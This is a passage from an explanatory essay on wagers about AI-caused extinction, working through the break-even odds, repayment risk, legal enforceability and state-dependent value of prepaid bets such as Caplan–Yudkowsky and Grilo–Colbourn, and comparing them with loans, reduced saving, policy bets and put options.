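| Gift deed, 2025 | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | More than 1 billion people are alive |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | AI has not ended the world |

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability of a prepaid bet depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation, because the optimist goes without his money for years. Suppose he pays $1 and will receive *k* dollars, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is alive after *T* years. At a real interest rate of *r*, a dollar grows to (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars over that time. A certain repayment of *k* dollars is therefore worth *k*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. If *p* is the probability of extinction before the date, he receives the repayment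 with probability 1 − *p*, and the bet breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × *k* / (1 + *r*)^*T* = 1

which gives

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*

An optimist gains on average if his credence in extinction is below *p*, and a pessimist gains if hers is above it.

In the 2017 bet, *k* is 2 and *T* is about 13. At a real interest rate of 5%, a dollar grows to $1.886 in 13 years, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1.886/2, or about 6%. At 2%, it grows to $1.294, and the break-even probability is about 35%. For Grilo's bet, which runs for 3.67 years, the break-even probability at 5% is 1 − 1.196/2, or about 40%.

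| Agreement | Optimist's yearly real return if the pessimist repays | Break-even at *r* = 5% | Break-even at *r* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 5.5% | 6% | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Gift deed | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | at least 19% | about 40% | about 46% |

The gift deed has two repayment dates, so its figures assume the same risk every year and give the total risk up to January 2028. The donor called the implied odds less favourable than Grilo's, since he gets back only one and a half times his money. But he gets part of it after sixteen months, and his yearly return is about the same.

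Caplan called the 2026 bet a much better deal for him than the original, because he would double his money in under four years. He added that AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so pessimists should think him even more certain to lose. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the new bet required a much higher estimate of the risk. At a 5% interest rate, Yudkowsky needed to believe only that extinction was 6% likely within thirteen years, while Colbourn needed to believe it was about 40% likely within four. Many people who are very worried about AI would accept the first bet and refuse the second.

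The formula assumes that a pessimist who is still alive always repays, that both sides use the same interest rate, and that the stakes are too small for risk aversion to matter. It also assumes that the money would otherwise do its owner some good before any catastrophe. He might have spent it on a holiday or given it to a charity that used it at once.

Even on those assumptions, an optimist's acceptance is weak evidence of his credence. At a 5% interest rate, Colbourn's promise of €20,000 is worth about €16,700 today if it is certain to be paid. An optimist who thinks extinction almost impossible expects to gain about €6,700 from the bet, one who thinks it 20% likely expects about €3,400, and one who thinks it 35% likely expects about €900. All three should therefore accept. Grilo's credence of one in ten million is below the 40% threshold, but so is the credence of almost everyone who works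 on AI safety.

Caplan's acceptance reveals even less than this. He described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. He was comparing the bet with an investment, and an investment is also worthless to its owner if everyone dies. Both options pay only if humanity survives, so the probability of survival cancels out:

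(1 − *p*) × *k* compared with (1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*)^*T*

The bet is better than a savings account whenever *k* is larger than (1 + *r*)^*T*, whatever *p* is. Someone who thought extinction 80% likely should also have taken Caplan's side if the only alternative was a savings account at 2%. Readers know that Caplan finds the danger fanciful because he says so, and the $100 adds almost no further evidence that he does.

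Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty before. According to a comment on Fox's post, he once proposed using long-term loans to bet on the date of an apocalypse, but dropped the idea after Hanson pointed out that many things affect interest rates.

Bettors can take the interest rate out of the bet by tying the payout to an index fund. Fox and Hanson once bet on which kind of advanced AI would come first, for whatever $3,000 in a share index fund would have grown to by then. In a prepaid extinction bet, the pessimist could likewise promise to repay *k* times what the optimist's payment would have grown to in an index fund. The fund's growth then cancels, and the break-even probability is 1 − 1/*k*, or 50% for a promise to repay double. This makes the pessimist's acceptance easier to interpret, but not the optimist's, since he would still rather have two units of the fund than one, however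 likely he thought extinction.

A pessimist's acceptance is better evidence of her beliefs than an optimist's is of his, because if she wants only the money, her credence must be at least the threshold. But when the stake is $100, someone could pretend to be a pessimist at little cost. A person who privately thought extinction by 2030 was 1% likely would have expected to lose about $53 by taking Yudkowsky's side, at a 2% interest rate. Colbourn had more at stake. He put his chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50%, above the 40% threshold, but he also wanted publicity for his cause and thought PauseAI could do much more with money in 2024 than in 2028.

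### Whether the pessimist will repay

Because the optimist pays the pessimist up front, he bears all the counterparty risk, which is the chance that the loser of a bet cannot or will not pay. He must wait years to collect if he wins.

Grilo calculated how much of this risk he could accept. He keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, which he expected to earn 5% a year after inflation, so his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028. Colbourn had promised €20,000, so Grilo would match the fund if he received 60% of the repayment on average. He expected 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him about himself. The calculation was essentially about Colbourn's reliability, because the share fund would also be worthless after an extinction.

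For an optimist who would otherwise spend the money, the 40% margin has to cover both extinction and default. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Colbourn won't pay even if Colbourn is alive, his break-even credence in extinction falls from 40% to about 34%. The margin on the 2017 bet was much smaller. At a 5% interest rate, a 6% chance of default would have used it up. An optimist may therefore turn down a prepaid bet because he doubts he will get his money, even if he is quite sure that humanity will survive.

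One commenter on Grilo's post thought such doubts were reasonable for anyone who bets against a sincere pessimist. If a person really expects the world to end within four years, a couple of years of damaged reputation matters little to her compared with having more to spend now. Holding money back is even harder for her to justify if she thinks spending it could help prevent the catastrophe. The commenter concluded that it would be irrational for anyone to accept such a bet with him in good faith.

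The commenter was disagreeing with Colbourn, who had written that only "an immoral sociopath" would plan to default. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, and that even at 90% he would object to burning the commons for short-term gain, because he thought that attitude had created the danger. Grilo had considered the possibility that Colbourn would keep the money to fight AI risk, but dismissed it because he expected the world to look about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more worried. Colbourn probably didn't share that expectation. If he does become more worried, he will have a stronger reason to give the €20,000 to PauseAI instead.

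An optimist is safer betting with someone who puts the chance of extinction by the settlement date at 50% than with someone who is certain of it. At 50%, she still has to plan for old age and will want people to trust her. At 99%, nearly any terms look good to her, and she has almost no reason to save for the repayment. Caplan finds it suspicious that pessimists don't borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but a pessimist who had done so would be a poor person to prepay, because Caplan would have to compete with her other creditors for repayment.

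Even if Colbourn is honest, he may be unable to pay. He offered to take bets of up to $250,000, and said that in the worst case he could sell a house he rents out. He also expected his investments to more than double over the period if humanity survived, helped by start-up companies and cryptocurrency. Those assets are risky, and a fall in their value would make him less able to pay every optimist he has bet with. In January 2028 he is due to pay both Grilo's €20,000 and the second instalment of the gift deed.

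The first instalment, $3,125 before adjustment for inflation, was due in July 2026. It was the earliest repayment due under any of the four agreements, which made it the first test of whether a pessimist would pay. By early December, neither man appeared to have said publicly whether Colbourn had paid it.

### Security for the debt

A lender who doubts a borrower usually asks for collateral, property the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. The simplest collateral would be cash in escrow, held by a third party until the settlement date, but this defeats the purpose of a prepaid extinction bet. If Colbourn receives €10,000 but has to lock up €20,000 of his own money to guarantee the repayment, he has €10,000 less to spend before the deadline than if he had never made the bet, and he loses the €20,000 if humanity survives. Yudkowsky made essentially this objection to Colbourn, and a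 commenter on Grilo's post told him he would do better to give the money to PauseAI directly.

Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth beyond the next five years anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of living that long. This is only a partial answer, since if he can sell those assets, he could also give them to PauseAI today, and every €20,000 would fund twice as much campaigning as the bet does.

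The bet makes more sense with collateral that is hard to spend, such as a building. Its owner can keep using it or renting it out until the settlement date, and the optimist can claim it if humanity is still alive then. Another commenter offered to bet between $1,000 and $10,000 if Colbourn secured the debt this way. Colbourn asked how, because someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that such a contract could not be enforced.

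He had also looked at smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and release it when set conditions are met. Users have to trust the program, and the borrower has to lock up far more than he owes in case the currency falls. To guarantee $20,000 even if the currency lost half its value, he would have to lock up $40,000. Ordinary escrow needs a trustworthy agent and would tie up his money for years. Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake, though he accepted that he could not expect strangers to take his word for it.

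Other people do rely on reputation for large sums. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that AI would bring explosive economic growth by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, and Ho alone could lose $200,000. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation", with no escrow. But no one in that bet receives money in advance, so a loser who refused to pay would only keep their own money.

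The advantage of reputation as security for an extinction bet is that the pessimist cannot use it up before the debt falls due. But how much she cares about losing it depends on how long she expects to live afterwards. If Colbourn still believes in January 2028 that extinction is a year or two away, he may value his reputation at less than €20,000.

Repaying in donations may also help. Colbourn thought donations made trust easier, and Grilo was more confident of repayment because Colbourn was not taking the money for himself. Grilo was used to donating thousands of euros a year, and his payment felt like another donation, which made the arrangement easier to justify to his family. It is less clear how repayment in donations would reassure someone who wants the cash back.

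### What the courts would do

Gambling debts were unenforceable in Britain until the law changed in September 2007. According to the official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* (2005), creditors can now enforce them like other personal or business debts, although a contract may still fail for the usual reasons, such as mistake, illegality or a lack of intention to be legally bound. Under HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, tax officials should deduct lawful gambling debts from the value of a dead person's estate.

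English courts can enforce a gambling debt even when the person owed the money broke the law by taking the bets. Two retired businessmen, Alan Solomon and Alan Spence, had bet with each other on sport for years before Spence stopped paying. In *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence*, the deputy judge, Stuart Isaacs (2026), found that Solomon had been running an unlicensed betting business. He still awarded Solomon more than £840,000, because the Act punishes unlicensed operators without cancelling their customers' debts.

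A single bet on extinction between acquaintances is in a stronger legal position than Solomon's. Isaacs distinguished an occasional bet with friends from a business, and noted that the Act doesn't require a licence for casual, non-commercial betting between individuals. The more likely weakness is that the parties may not have intended to be legally bound. Yudkowsky described some of his terms as part of a "semiformal understanding", and Grilo and Colbourn added what Grilo called informal signatures. A defendant could argue that neither side expected to go to court.

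The law in the United States varies by state. New York prohibits bets on any "unknown or contingent event whatever" (New York State Senate, *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes*, 2014), which is broad enough to cover the end of the world. *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* (Public.Law) voids contracts based on such bets, and *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-419* (Public.Law) lets anyone who has paid money on a prohibited bet sue to recover it. On a plain reading, an optimist in New York who had prepaid $250 could at best get that money back without interest, but not the $500 he was promised.

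The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming and betting contracts void* uses almost the same broad wording as the New York law. Virginia, where Caplan teaches, has a narrower rule. The Code of Virginia's *Gaming contracts void* covers money bet on a "game, horse race, sport or pastime", which does not obviously include human extinction. A court anywhere might also treat a prepaid bet as a loan, since ordinary loans also go unpaid if humans go extinct. The optimist would then have to comply with lending rules, and a real return of about 21% a year might draw scrutiny under them.

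Colbourn's 2025 agreement was meant to avoid these problems by replacing the bet with a gift. A contract in English law normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. A promise in a deed, a formal signed document, is binding without it, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. The donor could therefore give $5,000 to PauseAI US outright, and Colbourn could separately promise his two conditional gifts in a deed. The donor published a template because he thought doubts about enforceability were keeping others from making similar agreements. He warned that the deed was no guarantee, and that he had chosen it because it was the easiest option rather than the strongest. A court could still treat the two gifts together as a bet.

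Even an enforceable deed only gives the optimist the right to sue. Solomon's bets with Spence ended in 2022, but Solomon did not win his judgment until March 2026, after five days of hearings. That was worth the trouble for £840,000 owed by a multimillionaire, but it would not be for the $500 that Colbourn has promised Caplan. If a pessimist borrowed $250,000 and spent it all, there might be nothing left to recover.

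## What money is worth to someone who expects catastrophe

Even if every court would enforce the debt, a bet on catastrophe can be a bad deal for a pessimist, because she will have little use for her winnings if she is dead or the shops are empty. Decision theorists call the value of money state-dependent, meaning that the same sum can be worth more to a person in one outcome than in another.

Suppose a bet pays her *G* dollars if a catastrophe comes and costs her *L* dollars if it doesn't. Her credence in the catastrophe is *p*. An extra dollar is worth *v* to her if the catastrophe comes and *w* if it doesn't. She should accept the bet when

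*p* × *G* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × *L* × *w*

Only the ratio of the two values, *m* = *v*/*w*, matters. Her break-even probability is *L*/(*mG* + *L*), which is the ordinary rule when *m* is 1. As *m* falls towards zero, the break-even probability rises towards 100%, and at zero no odds make the bet worth taking.

The table applies this to four people who each assign a 30% chance to a catastrophe that some people survive. The last column shows the credence an observer would infer from the odds each person demands, if the observer assumed that a dollar always has the same value.

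| Value of a dollar after a catastrophe, compared with no catastrophe (*m*) | Smallest acceptable winnings per $1 staked | Credence an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.17 | 46% |
| 1 | $2.33 | 30% |
| 1/4 | $9.33 | 10% |
| 1/100 | $233 | 0.4% |

Someone who expects to need cash for food and a way out of the country might value a dollar after the catastrophe at two dollars today. Someone who expects the banks to have closed for good might value it at one cent. Even if both think the catastrophe is equally likely, the odds they accept on a bet could make the first look much more worried than the second.

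The economist Jacques Drèze raised this problem in 1961. A later example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University uses two currencies. In a simple version, a euro will be worth either $1 or $2 next year. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in the first case and a ticket that pays $1 in the second. If she values dollars, she must think the two cases equally likely. If she values euros, the second ticket pays her only half a euro, so she must think the second case twice as likely as the first. Both descriptions fit every bet she would make, so her bets cannot show which is correct. The three concluded that the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and their successor Leonard Savage fail when values depend on the outcome.

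In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also asking the person about hypothetical gambles in which she takes the probabilities as given. Her answers show how much she values money in each outcome, and her real bets then show her credence. But the observer has to trust what she says about imaginary choices, and people who challenge others to bet usually do so because they don't want to rely on words. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli still treated state-dependent value as the main obstacle to inferring beliefs from choices. He was more hopeful in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), and rejected the common view that the problem is solvable only when the person can influence the outcome. None of this helps interpret the response to a challenge on social media, which is a single yes or no at a single set of odds and depends on *p* and *m* together.

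Money can also lose its value if AI goes well, since an economy of extreme abundance would leave little worth buying. Around January 2025, Grilo offered Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, an even-money bet of €10,000 on whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's median date was slightly earlier, so the bet was mildly favorable to him judged by probability alone. He replied that he valued money much more before advanced AI than after it, and that Grilo was offering him money after it in exchange for money before it. If a dollar afterwards was worth a tenth as much to Kokotajlo, he would have needed to be 91% confident before he accepted.

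### Setting the repayment aside

A prepaid extinction bet is meant to solve this problem by giving the pessimist her money while it still has its full value. According to the lock-up argument, the bet doesn't work for a pessimist who makes sure she can repay.

A woman who bets on Colbourn's terms with Grilo receives €10,000 now and owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if she is alive 3.67 years later. If her savings earn 5% a year after inflation, she has to set aside about €16,700 today to be certain of paying. That leaves her with €6,700 less to spend than if she had not bet. If humanity dies out, she will have gone without that €6,700 in her last years, and the money she set aside will go unused. If humanity survives, the optimist collects it. She is worse off either way, however likely she thinks extinction is.

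This was Yudkowsky's objection to Colbourn, and a commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* likewise warned him not to "lock up $2X which you will never see again". The argument also undermines the advice in a 2012 Econlib post, which urged people who are confident of disaster to sell "uninsurance", policies that pay the buyer if the disaster doesn't happen, up to the value of everything they own. The post called this "money right there on the sidewalk" and described the seller's trustworthiness as the only real barrier. But a seller who proves her trustworthiness by keeping her wealth intact can't spend it before the disaster.

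Another commenter on Grilo's post thought that people were confusing the size of a pessimist's bank balance with how much she can spend over her life. He allowed two exceptions. She might plan to spend everything before the debt falls due, which should alarm the optimist. Or she might expect very high returns on her investments. If they double in 3.67 years, growing 21% a year, investing the €10,000 she received is enough to repay the debt. Colbourn expected his investments to do at least that well if humanity survived. But anyone who expects such returns should want to borrow at 21% even if they think extinction is impossible, so his acceptance of the bet is weaker evidence of his fears.

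A pessimist can also repay out of wages she hasn't earned yet. One proposal is to settle the bet on the agreed date but give the loser another year to pay. The pessimist can then spend all her savings before that date and, if the catastrophe doesn't happen, go back to work to earn the repayment. Suppose she has no savings and takes home €60,000 a year. The bet gives her €10,000 to spend now, and if she survives she repays a third of one year's pay. Without the bet, she couldn't spend that future pay in advance, so the lock-up argument doesn't apply to her and her credence in extinction matters again. However, the optimist has to trust her to repay, and the pessimist may have trouble finding a job if AI takes over most paid work without killing anyone.

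The lock-up argument is therefore decisive against any extinction bet that the pessimist fully secures with money she could otherwise spend. It is much weaker when the pessimist is trusted and has a good salary, little wealth and no easier way to borrow.

### Borrowing from a bank instead

Most people with a good salary can borrow more easily through an ordinary loan than through a bet on extinction. The borrower gets money now and in practice owes nothing if everyone dies, so the loan works like a prepaid extinction bet. Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's announcement of the 2017 bet, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" He thought the bet made sense only as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record. But Yudkowsky replied that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief of his.

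Kokotajlo (2020), in *How can I bet on short timelines?*, had already used Sumner's question as a reason to refuse. He put about a 50% chance on reaching a point of no return by 2030, after which nobody could prevent a catastrophe and money would be worth almost nothing to him. He therefore wrote that a low-interest loan would be better for him than a bet at any odds, even one that paid him up front. When a reader suggested taking $100 now and returning $1,000 in 2035, he answered that he had already made such a bet, and that a loan would cost him more like $130. His $130 estimate was optimistic, since it implies interest of under 2% a year, but the equivalent rate for the bet was nearly 17%.

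The same comparison applies to the €10,000 that Colbourn raised for PauseAI. Each row below shows the sum a person would give up in January 2028 if humanity survives, assuming nothing is due earlier.

| Way of raising €10,000 in 2024 | Yearly cost | Sum given up in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending savings that would have grown | 5% | €12,000 |
| Loan | 10% | €14,200 |
| Loan | 15% | €16,700 |
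| Extinction bet | 21% | €20,000 |

Any loan that costs less than 21% a year is a better deal for Colbourn than the bet, however likely he thinks extinction is, because extinction would cancel all of these costs. The gap is a little wider than the table shows, since banks quote interest before subtracting inflation, while Colbourn must add inflation to what he owes. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, called it a bad bet because he thought Colbourn could have borrowed $10,000 and repaid about $15,000 after four years. He also thought the market for this bet was simply the market for four-year personal loans.

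According to his reply in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn had applied for a mortgage on his property and failed, because lenders cared about income and he had only a small, irregular rent. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise above 15% over five years and he would risk losing the collateral. The lock-up argument also applies to such a loan, since he would have to pledge assets that he could otherwise sell and donate. The bet required no collateral, which has some value to someone who owns a house and some start-up shares but has no salary.

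Colbourn also thought that $10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he was right, the donation was worth making even at 21%. But a cheaper loan would have paid for the same donation, so this is no reason to raise the money by betting in particular. Unlike a loan, the bet brought publicity, which he said was his main motive. He would have preferred an opponent who wanted faster AI development to one who shared many of his concerns. A commenter objected that when people make losing bets to promote a cause, everyone else's bets become worse evidence of what they believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

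Repayments on real bank loans usually start at once, a drawback the table omits. A €10,000 loan at 10% over 44 months costs about €272 a month. If the borrower thinks extinction in that time is 50% likely, with the risk spread evenly, she expects to pay about €8,900 on the loan, compared with €10,000 on the bet, but much of the €8,900 leaves her account while money is still useful to her. If she thinks extinction is more than about 58% likely, the bet is cheaper. Stein-Perlman's criticism is therefore correct for moderate pessimists who can borrow at ordinary rates, but doubtful for those who are nearly certain of an early end.

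Grilo came to share Kokotajlo's view of loans during their exchange in 2025. He had proposed paying €10,000 up front and receiving €20,000 if superintelligence had not arrived by an agreed date. On the assumptions he had used for his bet with Colbourn, he could wait up to twelve years for repayment, and a doubling over twelve years costs the borrower only about 6% a year. If his donations would also do 5% less good each year, he could wait only six years. He also expected shares to do better than in the past, so he eventually wanted repayment around 2028. He conceded that on those terms Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan.

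Kokotajlo had accepted several prepaid bets from other people, worth about $1,000 in total, with repayment due in 2027 and 2030. He said that this was not rational and that he had done it to prove he was serious. He saw no reason to keep giving up money to prove the same point.

### Whether sincere pessimists would stop saving

Grilo argued that people who turn down a profitable bet because loans are cheaper should take out a loan instead, and keep borrowing until the next loan would cost as much as the bet. Caplan likewise found it suspicious that pessimists weren't borrowing massively, and wrote that people who took their own view seriously "obviously would".

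Most people can't borrow massive sums. The programmer Andy Jones told Kokotajlo in 2020 that most lenders will lend at most slightly more than the value of the borrower's collateral. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the same objection to Grilo. He said that borrowers who spend the money can't repay it, except for the small amount that lenders will advance against future wages, and that he knew of no loan that would let someone profit substantially from predicting doom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economics writers who argue that financial markets do not expect advanced AI soon, suggested that people who disagree with the markets could borrow cheaply and fund AI safety work. One reader replied that nobody makes unsecured loans for donations with most of the repayment due in fifteen years, and that student loans come closest.

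Saving less is a better test than borrowing more, because it needs no lender. How much less a sincere pessimist should save depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. Suppose she has a fixed sum to divide between her working life and an equally long retirement. Her savings earn nothing, she values each doubling of her spending equally, and extinction, if it happens, happens on the day she retires. If she gives herself a probability *s* of surviving, she should keep a share *s*/(1 + *s*) of the money for retirement.

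| Credence in extinction before retirement | Share of her money to keep for retirement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A pessimist with a 10% credence in catastrophe should save almost exactly as much as her neighbours, so her pension savings wouldn't reveal her belief. At 50% she should save substantially less, though she would still keep back a third of her money. Caplan's test works only on people who are close to certain. Yudkowsky accepts this much, and has written that someone who knew for sure that the world would end in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement.

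The test does apply to a computer science professor the psychologist Paul Bloom once met, who told a festival audience that AI was 99% likely to make humanity extinct in about ten years. When Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the man's opinion had no effect on how he lived. If the professor was putting a normal share of his salary into a pension, that would be real evidence that he did not believe his 99% estimate, or at least had never thought about what it implied.

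A common defence of saving is that people should plan for the worlds in which they survive. One LessWrong commenter argued that even if the universe has a 95% chance of vanishing overnight, today's choices matter only in the remaining 5%, where the savings will be useful. This holds for an overnight catastrophe, which leaves no time to spend anything, but not for one that is ten years away, because ten years of holidays, or of donations to prevent the catastrophe, are worthwhile whether or not it happens. At a 95% chance of catastrophe, the formula above leaves less than 5% of the money for retirement.

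Some pessimists have a better reason to save. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that if machines take everyone's jobs but property rights survive, people who own shares will become rich and people who depend on wages will have nothing. Someone who gives a 20% chance to extinction and a 40% chance to that outcome may sensibly save more than her neighbours. She has one reason to save less and another to save more, so an outsider who sees only her total savings can't tell how likely she thinks extinction is.

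Pessimists mostly report modest financial changes. Kokotajlo said that his family had not paid off its student loans and that he had bought a car on credit, with the longest repayment period he could get, when he could have paid cash. He had not looked into anything more ambitious because he found the research unpleasant, but he said he would accept a cheap $10,000 loan if someone handed it to him. Another participant took a pay cut of more than $100,000 a year in 2022 to work on AI risk, and also started spending more. Colbourn planned to keep about half his wealth, in line with his stated chance of survival. These examples come from a few volunteers on forums where people expect to have to defend their consistency, so they are weak evidence about pessimists in general.

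Even people who know they will die soon change their spending less than economic theory suggests. In studies of people who receive a terminal diagnosis, their medical bills rise and they give away or spend down some of their wealth, but they otherwise carry on much as before. The comparison with AI pessimists is imperfect, because many dying people are too ill to enjoy spending money, and most can leave it to their families, which nobody can do in an extinction. But a patient usually has much stronger evidence of what is coming than any AI forecaster does, and nobody takes his unchanged everyday spending as a sign that he secretly expects to live. In a reply to Cowen and Caplan that circulated on X, someone asked whether people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War were hypocrites if they kept their pensions. If sincere people so often fail to act on a forecast of their own deaths, an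 AI pessimist's continued saving is only weak evidence of insincerity.

### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2026 that pessimists make bets that pay out when a catastrophe becomes less likely, instead of looking for bets that pay out during one. His examples included a federal moratorium on new data centres before 2030, a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. A pessimist who bets that such a policy will pass is paid if it does, which is when she expects to live longer and can use the money. Losing the bet would matter less to her because she would expect to have less time left to use the money.

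The formula from the start of this section shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if the moratorium passes, and the pessimist agrees with the market that the chance is 10%. She gives herself an 80% chance of surviving the following decade with a moratorium and 40% without one, and she values money in proportion. If she spends $10 on contracts, she stands to gain $90:

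0.1 × $90 × 0.8 − 0.9 × $10 × 0.4 = $3.60

The bet is attractive to her even though the market price is exactly right. She should buy even if she thinks the moratorium is only 6% likely. She can bet against anyone with an opinion about Congress, not just optimists about AI.

One reader objected that the value of money might not rise steadily with the success of policy. If governments adopt excellent policies, the danger is over and further donations achieve little. If they adopt nothing, the situation is hopeless and donations again achieve little. Money would matter most in between, when a decent law has passed or narrowly failed and there is more work to do. Suppose a strong treaty has a 10% chance, a weak law 30% and nothing at all 60%, and that a dollar is worth 0.3, 1 and 0.2 to the pessimist in those three cases. A $10 bet on the treaty at the same price now brings her

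0.1 × $90 × 0.3 − $10 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = −$1.50

and she should decline it. Lermen replied that he had been thinking of money a person spends on herself, while his critic meant money for reducing the risk. For personal spending his argument mostly stands, although another reader added that a good outcome with very capable AI might make almost everything so cheap that money hardly mattered. For someone like Colbourn, who wants the money for campaigning, it is hard even to say which side of the bet to take.

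These bets are also poor evidence of what the pessimist fears. Someone who sees her buy contracts at 10 cents can't tell whether she thinks the moratorium is likely or thinks her life depends on it. If many pessimists bought for the second reason, the price would rise above the real chance that Congress will pass the moratorium. Other readers objected that a pessimist who stakes $100 on a moratorium gives whoever takes the other side a $100 reason to oppose it, and that she can't spend that $100 on campaigning for it until the bet settles.

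## The demand to bet through financial markets

A personal bet on AI requires a willing opponent, and at least one side has to trust the other to pay. A stock exchange removes both difficulties because it has buyers and sellers every working day and a clearing house guarantees their trades. Cowen thinks this leaves pessimists with little excuse not to bet.

In January 2023 his blog post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) presented an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected advanced AI soon, whether safe or dangerous. By November 2024 Cowen was arguing that worried people could show their sincerity by shorting the market, according to a post that *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces. In August 2026 he made a milder demand on Marginal Revolution, where he told pessimists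 to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in shares. If he was right about AI, they could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. He suspected that they weren't buying puts because, deep down, they didn't expect AI to turn out so badly.

### Shorting and put options

To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to the lender. If she sells at $100 and the price falls to $40, she keeps $60. If the price rises to $400, she loses $300, and her possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Someone who shorted AI shares during a boom could go bankrupt long before any catastrophe. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer thought that investors should never bet against an asset on balance, and Cowen says his own view is similar.

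A put gives its buyer the right to sell an asset on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike price, and she can lose only what she paid for it. Take a one-year put on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a strike price of 5,100. The index closed at 7,301.65 on 4 December 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat*, 2026), so the put would pay out only if the index fell by more than about 30%. A standard contract covers 100 units of the index. Suppose one costs $6,000, which is within Cowen's range.

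| Index after one year | Payment from the put | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 (no change) | $0 | −$6,000 |
| 5,475 (down 25%) | $0 | −$6,000 |
| 4,380 (down 40%) | $72,000 | $66,000 |
| 3,650 (down 50%) | $145,000 | $139,000 |

If the index will either halve or stay above the strike price, the break-even probability is 6,000/145,000, or about 4% a year. But a crash would shrink the buyer's other savings, making each dollar worth more to her. If a dollar were worth twice as much after a crash, the break-even probability would be about 2%. Cowen describes such a purchase as hedging rather than gambling.

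Suppose a pessimist sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and thinks half of the possible catastrophes would crash the stock market while people could still collect their winnings. For her, AI adds about 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a crash, which is too little to justify the put by itself. But the put would also pay out after a banking crisis or a war. If she thinks those add another 2 points a year, the total is 3%, and the put is worth buying as a hedge, though she would still expect to lose money on it on average. Someone who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe would have much less reason to buy, because AI would add only about 0.25 percentage points a year.

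### Expecting a boom first

The British science writer Tom Chivers thought Cowen had missed the point. In a passage that Cowen quotes, Chivers said he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, so shorting would be a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Yglesias made much the same argument, based on investment advice from people who worry about AI. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or to take a job at the AI company Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommended call options on index funds, which pay off if the funds rise above a set price. In his account, pessimists believe that AI will transform the world and that this could lead to human extinction. He argues that the first belief matters more to an investor, so the opposite of the pessimists' view, in financial terms, is that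 AI is a bubble.

Cowen replies that pessimists can own shares and also buy puts. This answers Chivers's objection to shorting, because the owner of a put can still profit from a boom. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund and one of the puts above would make $14,000 if the index rose by 20%. If it halved, she would lose $50,000 on the fund and make $139,000 on the put. The combination fails only if everyone dies without a crash first, which is the outcome Chivers had in mind when he called shorting pointless.

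Cowen dismisses long positions (bets on rising prices) as "easy bets" because even a buyer who is wrong can expect a normal return. However, a large holding of AI shares is much riskier than an index fund. Cowen wrote that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that concentrates on AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. Someone who accepts such swings with her own savings probably expects a boom. But an optimist who expected the same boom would buy the same shares, so her holding doesn't show how likely she thinks catastrophe is. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the pessimists that their view is so hard to tell apart from AI optimism.

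People may also buy AI shares for protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who hold them as partial insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. In the model, a higher risk of extinction weakens this motive, because the insurance is useful only to survivors.

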